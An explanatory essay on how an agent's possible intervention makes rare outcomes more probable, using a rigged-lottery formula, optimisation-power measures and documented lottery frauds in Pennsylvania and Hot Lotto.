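# Whether an agent's intervention can make an improbable outcome likely

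## How does a possible intervention change the odds of a rare event?

Some outcomes that chance would almost never produce become far more probable once someone wants them and can bring them about. The usual example is a rigged lottery. In a fair draw with ten million tickets, each ticket has one chance in ten million. If the person running the draw wants a particular ticket to win, one in ten million is no longer a good estimate of its chances. The same problem arises when people estimate the probability of any event that somebody might arrange, such as an attack on a power station or harm from a capable AI system.

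People who discuss rare events often go from claiming that an agent makes an outcome more likely than chance would to claiming that the outcome is likely. The first claim is usually easy to support, but the second is much stronger and needs its own evidence. A lottery illustrates the difference well because the arithmetic is short.

### A lottery with an interested organiser

Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, tell an invented story about John, the president of the Georgia State Lottery, and his wife Donna. The lottery sells a little over 10 million numbered tickets to about 4 million people. Donna buys three tickets, John buys none, and Donna wins. The local media allege corruption. John answers that someone had to win, that almost every player had a small chance, and that nobody would have complained if a stranger with as few tickets had won.

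Gurevich and Passmore ask what a court should make of this. Their story also raises the question of what Donna's odds of winning were on the morning of the draw.

John's defence is sound but incomplete. Fallacy Files' *The Lottery Fallacy* describes a simpler case, with a million tickets, one winner called Larry and a sore loser who holds a thousand tickets. The loser argues that Larry must have cheated, since the odds against him were a million to one. He could have said the same of any winner. Each ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but some ticket had to win, so a one-in-a-million event was certain to happen. Donna's case differs in a way that John's defence overlooks, because an observer could have named her in advance as the player whom the man in charge would most like to see win.

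A chance process, such as a fair draw or an earthquake, is one whose result no one selects. Whether a result happened by chance depends on the process that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives the example of a tossed coin that lands heads, which looks the same as a coin someone placed heads up, though only the tossed coin shows heads by chance. Donna's winning ticket would likewise look the same after a fair draw as after a crooked one.

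An agent is a person, group or AI system that chooses its actions according to the results it wants. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test by defining agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that its customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would sit there just the same in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. A cheating John is an agent, because he would have aimed for three other tickets if Donna had bought those instead. The lottery drum is not an agent, because it would have turned as before.

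An intervention is an action by which an agent changes which outcome occurs. In the causal models that Kenton and colleagues use, an equation determines each variable from its causes, and an intervention replaces that equation with another. The winning number normally depends on how the drum turns, but after John's tampering it is whatever number he has set. Knowing the outcome in advance is not an intervention. A clerk who sees the winning number early and bets a colleague on it doesn't change the draw. But if the clerk tells Donna the number while tickets are still on sale, and she buys that ticket, the clerk has intervened by changing who wins. An agent's target is the outcome, or set of outcomes, it is trying to bring about.

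A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, used as a starting estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past frequencies are a guide only if they come from trials with the same kind of setup. Decades of honest draws therefore give an excellent base rate for honest draws, but a poor one for a draw that a husband with a stake in the result can influence. For that draw, we also need the base rate of cheating by organisers. Gurevich and Passmore treat the fact that some lottery organisers have cheated as relevant background, but they don't estimate how often it happens.

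### The formula

There is a rule for turning known chances into expectations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* states it with a condition attached. Reasonable people who know the chance of an outcome should set their confidence to that chance, provided they know nothing else of relevance. Someone who knows who runs the Georgia lottery, and to whom he is married, does know something else. Four numbers are enough to take account of it:

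- p is the probability of the outcome by chance.
- r is the probability that an agent intervenes.
- a is the probability that an intervening agent aims at this outcome.
- s is the probability that an intervening agent succeeds.

Call the outcome E, here "Donna wins". There are three ways the day can go. John may intervene successfully on Donna's behalf, which has probability r·s·a, and then she wins for certain. He may intervene successfully for somebody else, with probability r·s·(1 − a), and then she certainly loses. Or no intervention succeeds, because John never tried or because he tried and failed. This has probability 1 − r·s, and it leaves Donna with her ordinary chance p. Adding up the ways in which she wins gives

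P(E) = r·s·a + (1 − r·s)·p

The probability of the outcome is the probability that someone successfully arranges it, plus the probability that nobody does and it happens by chance.

This is an ordinary application of the law of total probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* give the general rule that a person who does not know which of several chances is the true one should have a confidence equal to the average of those chances, each weighted by how probable it is. Donna's possible chances are 1, 0 and p.

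Statisticians have long used a formula of the same form, called *Huber's contamination*, to model data with outliers, with no agent involved. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes it as a draw in two steps. An observation comes from the ordinary distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the overall distribution is (1 − ε)P + εQ. Substituting r·s for ε and letting Q give Donna probability a produces the lottery formula. The agent matters because it affects which outcomes Q makes likely. A faulty machine is also a contaminant, but there is no particular reason to expect its errors to favour the organiser's wife.

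The formula rests on assumptions, which hold better for some events than for others.

It assumes that the outcomes exclude one another, so that Donna loses any draw rigged for someone else. Whether they do depends on what counts as an outcome. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* examines a Philippine lottery draw on 1 October 2022 in which 433 people won the jackpot. Only one combination can win such a draw, but many players can choose it, so one player's win doesn't rule out another's.

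It also assumes that s is the same for every target. If some tickets are easier to rig for than others, the first term should use the success rate for Donna's tickets, and the second should use the average over all the targets John might choose. Outside lotteries, this is probably the least realistic assumption, since some aims are much harder to achieve than others.

Finally, it assumes that a failed attempt leaves the draw fair. A failed attempt might instead tilt the draw slightly towards Donna or get her disqualified. The error is small with the figures used below. For example, if failed attempts gave her one chance in ten, her total chance of winning would rise by about 1 per cent.

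### The worked example

Suppose there are exactly 10 million tickets, so p is 3 in 10 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that John tampers with the draw (r = 0.0001), that he would do so only for his wife (a = 1), and that he would succeed nine times in ten (s = 0.9). The value of r is made up for this example. A real estimate would have to start from the record of real organisers.

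In 100 million such lotteries, John would tamper with 10,000 and succeed in 9,000, and Donna would win all 9,000. The other 99,991,000 draws would be fair, and she would win about 30 of them. That makes 9,030 wins, or about 1 in 11,000. If every draw were fair, she would win only about 30. A 1 in 10,000 chance that her husband tampers with the draw therefore makes her about 300 times as likely to win.

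She will still almost certainly lose. In more than 9,999 of every 10,000 such lotteries the prize goes to somebody else.

Even a very slight suspicion of cheating can change the estimate. An arranged win is as likely as a chance win when r·s·a equals p, which with these values of s and a happens at r = 1 in 3 million. Someone who thinks there is even a 1 in 3 million chance that John would cheat for Donna should therefore double the probability that the ticket count suggests. When p is this small, the fair-draw figure is a good estimate only for someone who is extraordinarily confident that the draw is fair.

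### Who gains and who loses

Rearranging the formula shows when an intervention helps:

P(E) − p = r·s·(a − p)

If a successful intervention is possible, the outcome becomes more probable than chance exactly when a is greater than p, meaning that an agent who intervenes successfully is more likely to produce the outcome than the chance process is. If a equals p, the probability stays the same, and if a is less than p, it falls.

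An intervention can greatly change its target's chances while barely changing anyone else's. The values of a for all the players add up to one, and so do the values of p, so whatever one outcome gains, the others lose. Donna gains about 9 chances in 100,000, and each of the other 9,999,997 tickets loses about 9 parts in a trillion. A stranger with three tickets loses less than one part in 10,000 of his already tiny chance.

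The case where a equals p applies to an observer who suspects cheating but has no idea whom it favours. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest version in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If a coin is biased but nobody knows towards which side, the probability of heads on the first throw is still one half, because the bias is as likely to work against heads as for it. In the Philippine draw, a player picked six numbers from 55, which allows about 29 million combinations. The winning numbers were 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, which looked suspicious to many people. But if corrupt officials had fixed the draw by choosing six numbers at random beforehand, that combination would have had the same 1 chance in 29 million as in an honest draw, according to a Scientific American article based on an analysis by the mathematician Terence Tao. The article also gives a case where a is less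 than p. Sensible cheats would have rejected such a conspicuous combination and picked another, so this kind of rigging makes that combination less probable than it would be in an honest draw.

An intervention with an unknown target leaves the odds of a single draw unchanged, but it makes repeated wins more likely if the favourite stays the same. Suppose Laplace's coin lands on one side 60 per cent of the time, but we don't know which side. The probability of heads on one throw is still 0.5, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.26 (the average of 0.36 and 0.16) instead of 0.25. The effect can be much larger in a lottery. Suppose a player has one ticket in each of two draws of 10 million tickets, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody is rigging both draws for the same unknown ticket holder, again with s = 0.9 in each. The player's chance of winning either draw is unchanged,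 but the chance of winning both is about 800 times what it would be in two fair draws.

Even for one draw, "no idea whom it favours" can be turned into probabilities in more than one way. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, warns that the step from "no reason to favor" one possibility over another to "equal probability" quickly leads to paradoxes. The Georgia lottery shows how the trouble starts. Gurevich and Passmore observe that one can list its possible results by winning ticket or by winning person. An observer who spreads the suspicion evenly over tickets gives Donna a = 3 in 10 million, the same as p. One who spreads it evenly over the 4 million players gives her 1 in 4 million, or 2.5 in 10 million, slightly less than p. On the second calculation, a rigger with unknown tastes slightly lowers Donna's chance and raises the chance of everyone who bought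 one or two tickets. The amounts are negligible here, but ignorance alone cannot settle which list to use, because that choice is a judgment about how riggers choose.

Someone who suspects an intervention usually has only partial knowledge of its target. Gurevich and Passmore model John's circle as his close relatives and close friends, but they concede that he might be readier to cheat for a relative than for a friend, or might have a secret lover whom nobody has listed. Suppose ten people close to John hold three tickets each and he is equally likely to favour any of them. Donna's a drops to 0.1 and her probability of winning to about 1 in 108,000, which is still 31 times the chance value. The probability that someone close to John wins is about 1 in 10,800. An observer can be much more confident that John would help someone in this group than that he would help a particular member, and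 can therefore make a stronger forecast about the group.

### More likely than chance, and likely

An agent therefore needs only a > p and r·s > 0 to raise an outcome above chance. These conditions are very easy to meet for a rare event, but they are not enough to make the outcome likely. The table starts from the worked example and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Donna's probability of winning | Multiple of the chance value |
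|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1 in 10,000, s = 0.9, a = 1) | 1 in 11,000 | 301 |
| r rises to 1 in 100 | 1 in 111 | 30,000 |
| r falls to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 830,000 | 4 |
| s rises to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 334 |
| s falls to 0.1 | 1 in 97,000 | 34 |
| a falls to 0.5 | 1 in 22,000 | 151 |
| a falls to 0.01 | 1 in 830,000 | 4 |
| a falls to 0 | 1 in 3.3 million | just under 1 |

Perfect skill would barely improve Donna's odds. Raising s from 0.9 to 1 increases her chance of winning from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is the maximum because John cannot arrange a win more often than he intervenes. When p is negligible, the probability of the outcome is close to the product r·s·a, which is never larger than its smallest factor. Donna is therefore more likely than not to win only if r, s and a each exceed one half, but this is not sufficient. If all three are 0.7, her probability is about 0.34, and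 if all three are 0.8, it is just over one half.

An agent that is certain to act, with a known aim, can still be far from certain to succeed. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. A mouse that wants the cheese goes right and gets it 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it chose its direction by tossing a coin.

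The size of the multiple is a bad guide to whether an outcome is likely. If Donna held one ticket instead of three, with everything else as in the worked example, her probability of winning would hardly change, at 1 in 11,100, but the multiple would triple to about 900. With thirty tickets, her probability would be 1 in 10,800 and the multiple only 31. The multiple is large when the outcome was very unlikely by chance, whatever the agent is like. Calculating it also requires knowing how likely the outcome was by chance. For the lottery, one can count tickets. For other events, someone has to choose the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes that choice explicit by starting from a "default distribution", which describes what to expect if the agent does not act or takes some default action. An analyst who picks a different default will get a different multiple for the same agent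 and outcome.

The same caution applies to measures of an agent's power. In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes measuring it in bits by the size of the target an agent can hit, with each bit halving the target. Twenty bits correspond to a target of one in a million, and landing the prize on one of Donna's three tickets takes nearly 22. An organiser who can do that reliably is a powerful agent with respect to the draw. Yudkowsky adds that the more intelligent he thinks an agent is, the more probability he will put on outcomes he believes it prefers. That is right as a statement about s, with the belief about preferences supplying a. Without such a belief, power gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. If the agent may never use its power on the matter at hand, the calculation also needs r, which the number of bits doesn't help to estimate.

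Repetition can make up for a small r, depending on what r stands for. Suppose that Donna buys three tickets every week for ten years. If John is tempted again each week, with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding, she has about a 4.6 per cent chance of winning at least once. But the 1 in 10,000 may instead reflect uncertainty about whether John is someone who cheats every week or someone who never does. In that case, her chance of winning at least once in 520 draws is about 1 in 3,900, and more than half of that comes from ordinary luck in the fair draws. Her chance is more than 150 times higher under the first reading than under the second. Anyone who argues that a rare event will happen eventually because some agent has many opportunities to cause it should say which reading applies.

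### Before the draw and after it

The discussion so far concerns how probable the outcome is. Once Donna has won, people ask whether someone arranged it, and the answer can look very different even with the same numbers. Before the draw, her chance of winning is 1 in 11,000. After she wins, there is strong reason to suspect John, because on the assumed figures rigging accounts for 9,000 of her 9,030 wins.

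The backward question also requires a stricter definition of arranging an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal does not arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then enters the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but did not cause it, because it would have happened whatever he did. Similarly, John could have tried to rig the draw and failed, and his wife could then have won fairly. With the figures above, the probability of this is about 3 in a trillion. For outcomes that chance produces fairly often, it is much more plausible that an agent could want a result, try for it and see it happen without having caused it.

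Answering the backward question requires Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. The answer to the forward question depends mainly on s, which in turn depends on the means an agent has to bring about an improbable outcome.

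## By what means can an agent make a rare outcome likely?

A lottery official who can set the machine that draws the numbers can choose the result directly. Most agents have less control and have to search, wait or steer. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, compares humanity reaching a near-best future to an expedition sailing to an uninhabited island. The difficulty depends on how large and close the island is, how well the crew can navigate, and how many attempts they can make. Much the same factors determine s, the probability that an intervening agent succeeds.

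### Trying again

Repetition needs no skill. If a single blind attempt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A burglar who dials random combinations on a safe that has 1,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of opening it within 1,000 tries and a 99 per cent chance within about 4,600. If each try independently has a small probability p of success, reaching a 99 per cent chance takes about 4.6/p tries (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). A burglar who crosses off the combinations that failed is certain to succeed by the thousandth try. Similarly, someone who buys one lottery ticket in each of many draws needs about 46 million tickets for a 99 per cent chance of a one-in-ten-million win, while a syndicate that buys all 10 million tickets in one draw is certain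 to win.

As with John's weekly temptation to cheat, the formula overestimates the chance of success when the attempts are not independent. If a trick opens only one model of safe in 1,000, repeating it on a safe it failed to open will not help.

It is also too optimistic when failure has consequences. If each try at the combination has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the safe and a 1 in 100 chance of bringing the guard, the burglar can't count on thousands of tries. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that it rules out any more attempts, his probability of ever succeeding is p/(p + q), or 1 in 11, even if he is willing to keep trying indefinitely.

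### Testing before acting

An agent can avoid many of these consequences by generating a large number of candidate plans, testing them on a model or a prototype, and carrying out only one that passes. An outsider then sees only the successful attempt.

How much this helps depends on the test. Suppose that 1 chemical compound in 1,000 cures a disease, and that a laboratory test passes every compound that works along with 1 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100,000 compounds, the test passes 100 that work and 999 that don't. A compound that passes therefore has a 9 per cent chance of working, about 90 times the chance of one picked at random. If the chemist adds a second, equally good test whose errors are independent, only about 10 ineffective compounds pass both and the chance rises to 91 per cent, but if the second test wrongly passes the same compounds as the first, the chance stays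 at 9 per cent.

Once a few compounds have passed the chemist's tests, making more doesn't help, because the proportion of duds among those that pass stays the same. From then on, only better testing can raise s.

### Waiting for a good moment

Suppose the burglar has 1 chance in 1,000 of getting into a building on an ordinary night. On one night in 500 the guard is off sick, and his chance rises to one half. If he picks a night at random, he succeeds about 1 time in 500. If he watches the building and goes in only when the guard is away, he succeeds half the time, although he is no better at burglary than before. A base rate taken from burglars who chose their nights at random would underestimate his chance of success by a factor of 250.

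Waiting for the guard to be away can take years. The guard has a 52 per cent chance of missing at least one night within a year, so a burglar with a one-year deadline and one attempt has about a 26 per cent chance of success overall. To be 99 per cent sure of getting an opportunity, he would have to wait more than six years. Waiting also helps only if he can tell from the street when the guard is away.

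### Correcting course

Many outcomes need a long series of things to go right. For example, a route might have 20 junctions, each with two turnings, and only one sequence of turnings that leads to the destination. A driver who tosses a coin at every junction gets there on average once in 1,048,576 trips. A driver who picks the right turning 95 per cent of the time gets there on about 36 per cent of trips (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

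The result is sensitive to the driver's reliability and the length of the route. A driver who is right 90 per cent of the time arrives on 12 per cent of trips, and one who is right 99 per cent of the time arrives on 82 per cent. With 100 junctions, a driver who is right 95 per cent of the time arrives on only 0.6 per cent of trips, though this is still more than 10^27 times as often as a coin-tosser, who would arrive about once in 10^30 trips.

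These figures apply if a single wrong turning ruins the trip. If the driver instead notices nine wrong turnings out of ten and goes back once to choose again, still with 95 per cent reliability, they get each junction right 99.3 per cent of the time and complete the 20-junction route on 86 per cent of trips. Correcting mistakes in this way helps more than raising the reliability of the original choices to 99 per cent.

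In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) uses this kind of correction to define an optimising system. Such a system tends to move from any of a broad set of starting arrangements (its basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a building crew in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes some walls overnight, the crew replaces them the next day and still finishes the house. Another is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If a user overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer.

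The definition covers more than agents. It includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it starts, and a tree that keeps growing after it loses a branch. Flint then adds a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system now copes with more kinds of disturbance. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also give it a different target, whereas no tiny change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else. Flint calls this property retargetability, and it is closer to what people usually mean by an agent than robustness is.

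The robot also adds a new weak point. Cutting a wire or flipping one bit in its memory may disable it, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. An estimate of s therefore has to allow for disturbances to the agent as well as to its surroundings.

### Small pushes in the right direction

An agent that knows where to push can also produce an outcome with much less force than a random push would need. The clearest measurements come from image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. Disturbing the picture moves the point, and the label changes if the point crosses into another region.

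Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that robustness to random noise is very different from robustness to a chosen disturbance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated the difference for a broad class of classifiers. Where the classifier's decision boundary near a picture is almost flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest chosen disturbance that changes the classification, where d is the number of dimensions. For the picture above, the factor is about 390.

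A chosen push can be much shorter than a random one because the shortest way across a flat boundary lies in one particular direction. A random push spreads its length over all d dimensions, so typically only about 1/√d of that length points in that direction. A random push 100 times as long as the shortest chosen push that crosses the boundary will cross it about once in 20,000 tries. At 390 times the length, it will cross about once in six.

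Even limited choice over the disturbance helps an agent. If the agent can choose only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on image networks of the time, using 1,000 pictures for each network and subspaces ranging from the whole space to one hundredth of its dimensions. The average disturbance needed was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. They also changed a network's label for one picture by adding to it copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that were too faint for a person to notice.

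*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, such as rounding errors and noise that affects only a few of the numbers. Its bounds also accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image networks. The factor of √d still depends on the boundary being nearly flat, and it reflects what the agent knows as much as what it intends. As the 2016 paper notes, finding the smallest disturbance requires full knowledge of the classifier. An agent that wants to change the label but doesn't know which way to push does no better than noise.

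### Measuring the result in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives a formula for the bits that he uses to measure an agent's power. List the possible outcomes in the agent's order of preference, and find what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes. The agent has achieved 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. The paper also replaces the share of outcomes with the probability of doing at least this well by default, which matters when some outcomes are more likely than others. For the coin-tossing driver, all routes are equally likely, so reaching the one right destination counts as 20 bits.

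The figure does not reflect how reliably the agent gets the result. A driver who is right at 95 per cent of junctions and one who is right at 99 per cent both score 20 bits on arrival, though the better driver arrives more than twice as often. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure also ignores the number of trials. Someone who reaches the destination after five million trips steered by coin tosses gets the same score for the last trip as someone who drives straight there. A commenter on the later essay imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits.

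Scoring outcomes only by their order ignores how far apart they are, so the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that a ranking alone doesn't let us total an agent's performance over a period, only pick out a particular moment, such as its worst or median one.

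Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. Bits are useful for stating how small a target is, but a forecaster who wants to know whether the agent will hit it still has to estimate s.

### Improbable compared with what?

*Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that an outcome is improbable only to a particular observer. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years in advance, so its collision with a planet may not be improbable to them. Many people would call Elon Musk a powerful agent because Tesla and SpaceX succeeded against the odds, but a good enough predictor would have expected them to succeed. One commenter replied that the agent still has to achieve the outcome, even if a predictor can anticipate it.

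*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022) describes a problem with saying that a capable agent hits small targets, where "small" means improbable. Anyone who knows the agent is there should expect it to hit the target, so the target is no longer improbable. A commenter suggested using the target's probability with no agent present, or with an agent that acted at random. A co-author replied that it can be hard to say what would happen without the agent, but that this is easier when the agent's presence is uncertain. In the lottery example, an observer who isn't sure whether John will cheat already has a probability for the outcome if he doesn't.

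In other cases there are several possible baselines, and they can give very different answers. If the baseline is a world without the driver, the car stays parked and has no chance of arriving, so reaching the destination counts as infinitely many bits. It counts as 20 bits compared with a driver who tosses coins, and only one bit compared with an ordinary driver who has a map and arrives half the time. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point about tacos, which are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and argued that choosing the default distribution is basically the entire problem.

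One measures the difference an agent made against what would have happened without its intervention, which is what p represents in the lottery formula. This comparison is not enough to identify agents, since without the asteroid there would have been no collision either. The asteroid does not count as an agent because it would not have steered towards the planet if the planet had been somewhere else.

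One should compare an agent's behaviour with random action to find out whether it could be an accident. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this for a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. The paper measures how much better one can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it cares about the cheese than by assuming that it moves at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and always going to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

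The baseline objection weakens forecasts less than it weakens measures of power, because a forecast barely depends on p once p is far smaller than r·s·a. The objection is a good reason to distrust any claim about how improbable an achievement was in itself, but it doesn't show that agents cannot make such outcomes likely.

### Reaching the target by another route

An agent can reach its target in a way that nobody foresaw. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device called an outcome pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner sets it for heads and tosses a coin, the coin lands heads, though nothing has pushed it. The pump only selects an outcome, without planning or steering towards it.

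In the story, the owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The owner sets the pump to favour futures in which the mother is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Whether this happens depends on how extreme the request is. Suppose that, before the owner touches the pump, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a firefighter will carry the mother 20 metres clear, a 1 in 1 million chance that an explosion will throw her 100 metres, and no other way out. If the pump keeps every future in which she is outside, the firefighter saves her in 99.9 per cent of them. If it keeps only the futures in which she is at least 100 metres away, the explosion accounts for all of them. The pump favours whichever qualifying route was most likely to begin with,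 so it will usually meet a modest request by an ordinary route. In Yudkowsky's example, the explosion happens because the owner rewards distance without limit.

In the lottery formula, s therefore has to refer to the target the agent actually pursues. The probability that the pump gets the mother out of the building may be close to one while the probability that it saves her life is close to zero. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the example is about how much information it takes to describe what people value, not about an AI. He treats whether a machine could understand what people value as a separate question.

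The pump cannot violate the laws of physics, and if the requested outcome is too unlikely, the pump breaks down before the outcome occurs. The burglar's formula p/(p + q) also applies here. If the target has a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring on each run and the pump has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, it will fail first about 999 times in 1,000.

### What limits an agent

None of these methods helps an agent whose actions have no effect on the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for their measure, which is always zero when the agent's decisions cannot influence what its goal depends on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay observed that intelligence cannot influence a fair roulette wheel, helps slightly at blackjack, and helps a great deal in chess and Go. A roulette player can still become likely to see a favourite number by staying for more spins. On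 a wheel with 37 numbers, it has a 1 in 37 chance of coming up on any spin, but a 99 per cent chance of coming up at least once in 170 spins.

Steering also requires feedback. A driver who chooses each turning by tossing a coin, and learns only at the end of each trip whether the whole route was right, needs about 4.8 million trips for a 99 per cent chance of reaching the destination. If a passenger points out each wrong turning as it happens, the same driver arrives on the first trip, after about ten corrections.

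Feedback matters more in chaotic systems, because small errors in them grow quickly. Flint gives the example of a table of moving billiard balls, where if someone shifts one ball by a few inches, all of them are likely to come to rest in different places. Suppose an error grows tenfold with every collision. To get a ball within a millimetre of a chosen spot after six collisions, a player must get the first shot right to within a millionth of a millimetre. Planning such a shot is hopeless, but a player who may stop the balls and move them by hand can put them anywhere. Chaos is therefore much less of an obstacle to agents who can keep intervening than to those who can act only once.

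Blind repetition takes 1/p tries on average, so at a dollar a try, a one-in-ten-million outcome costs about 10 million dollars. An agent who values the outcome at less than that has no reason to start, which lowers r as well as s.

If an outcome is physically impossible, p is zero and no number of attempts will produce it. Physics also limits how long an agent can maintain an outcome. Flint points out that any sealed system eventually exhausts its power source and decays, so the crew can keep rebuilding its house only for a finite time.

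Other agents may want a different outcome. Flint's builders can recover from a visitor who removes a few walls one night, but not from one who comes back every night and removes more than they have built. An opponent who learns from failed attempts can also make repetition less effective. Suppose a burglar's first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the owner improves the locks after each failure, halving the chance each time. Even with unlimited attempts, the burglar has about a 19 per cent chance of ever getting in. If the owner had done nothing, the burglar would have had a 99 per cent chance of getting in within 44 attempts.

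## What happened in lotteries that were rigged?

The burglars and drivers above are invented, along with their success rates. In real lotteries, we can measure an intervention's effect because we can count the possible results of a draw and calculate the odds by chance alone. Three American cases are well documented. In Pennsylvania and in the Hot Lotto game, people who worked on the draw tampered with it. In Texas, a group of gamblers bought nearly every combination without tampering with the draw.

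### Weighted balls in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania Lottery's Daily Number had three digits, drawn live on television from three machines that each held balls numbered 0 to 9. In a fair draw, 666 had 1 chance in 1,000. In 1980 Nick Perry, who announced the draw, had a colleague at the television station make replicas of the balls and weight all of them except the 4s and 6s. That left eight likely results (444, 446, 464, 466, 644, 646, 664 and 666), and on 24 April the machines produced 666.

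If the weights worked perfectly, the chance of 666 rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8. But Perry's group could win with any of the eight numbers made up of 4s and 6s, because two of his business partners, the brothers Jack and Peter Maragos, had travelled around the state that day buying tickets on all of them. In a fair draw, the chance that one of the eight comes up is 0.8 per cent. It rises to 86 per cent if the weights make each machine produce a 4 or a 6 on 95 per cent of draws, and to 97 per cent if they do so on 99 per cent of draws.

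The swap required several people. The balls were kept in a room with two locks. Perry had one key and Edward Plevel, a lottery official, had the other. On a few occasions, Plevel left the balls unguarded for several minutes. A stagehand switched them for replicas before the draw and switched them back afterward, and the colleague who had made the replicas burned them within half an hour of the broadcast.

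The betting exposed the scheme, because lottery officials and illegal bookmakers noticed unusually heavy play on eight numbers, and then a handful of people turned in a large share of the winning tickets. An anonymous tip led investigators to a bar near Philadelphia, where an employee remembered one of the brothers making a phone call and holding up the receiver so the listener could hear the lottery machine printing. Phone records traced the call to the announcer's booth at Perry's station. The conspirators had won about $1.18 million of a record $3.5 million payout, but they kept little of it. A jury convicted Perry in 1981, and he died in 2003 without admitting any part in the plot.

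### Predictable numbers in Hot Lotto

The Iowa Lottery and more than a dozen others jointly ran Hot Lotto, a game in which a computer chose the numbers. Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, the non-profit that organised the game. According to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, he also wrote the software that was supposed to pick random numbers on computers used by 37 state and territorial lotteries.

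Tipton added code that made the results predictable if a draw took place after 8 p.m. on 27 May, 23 November or 29 December, and the date fell on a Wednesday or a Saturday. Anyone testing the system on any other evening would have found an ordinary random number generator. Only six days from 2005 to 2011 met both the date and weekday conditions. Tipton's associates won on three of them: in Colorado on 23 November 2005, in Wisconsin on 29 December 2007 and in Oklahoma on 23 November 2011. He bought a winning Hot Lotto ticket himself for the draw on a fourth, 29 December 2010.

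A Hot Lotto player in 2010 chose five numbers from 39 and another from 19, which allows 10,939,383 combinations. (Houston Press gives odds of 29 million to one, which match a later version of the game with more numbers.) The best court evidence on how many combinations Tipton still had to play comes from the Iowa Court of Appeals. Courthouse News reported that he submitted two sets of numbers because either of two computers could make the draw. On that account, each set's chance of winning rose from 1 in 10.9 million to about 1 in 2, and one of the two was almost certain to win.

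The court relied on circumstantial evidence before Tipton confessed, so his code may not have left exactly two possible combinations. The exact number matters little for his chance of winning. If the code had left 500, each would have had about 22,000 times its fair chance of being drawn, and he could have bought tickets for all of them.

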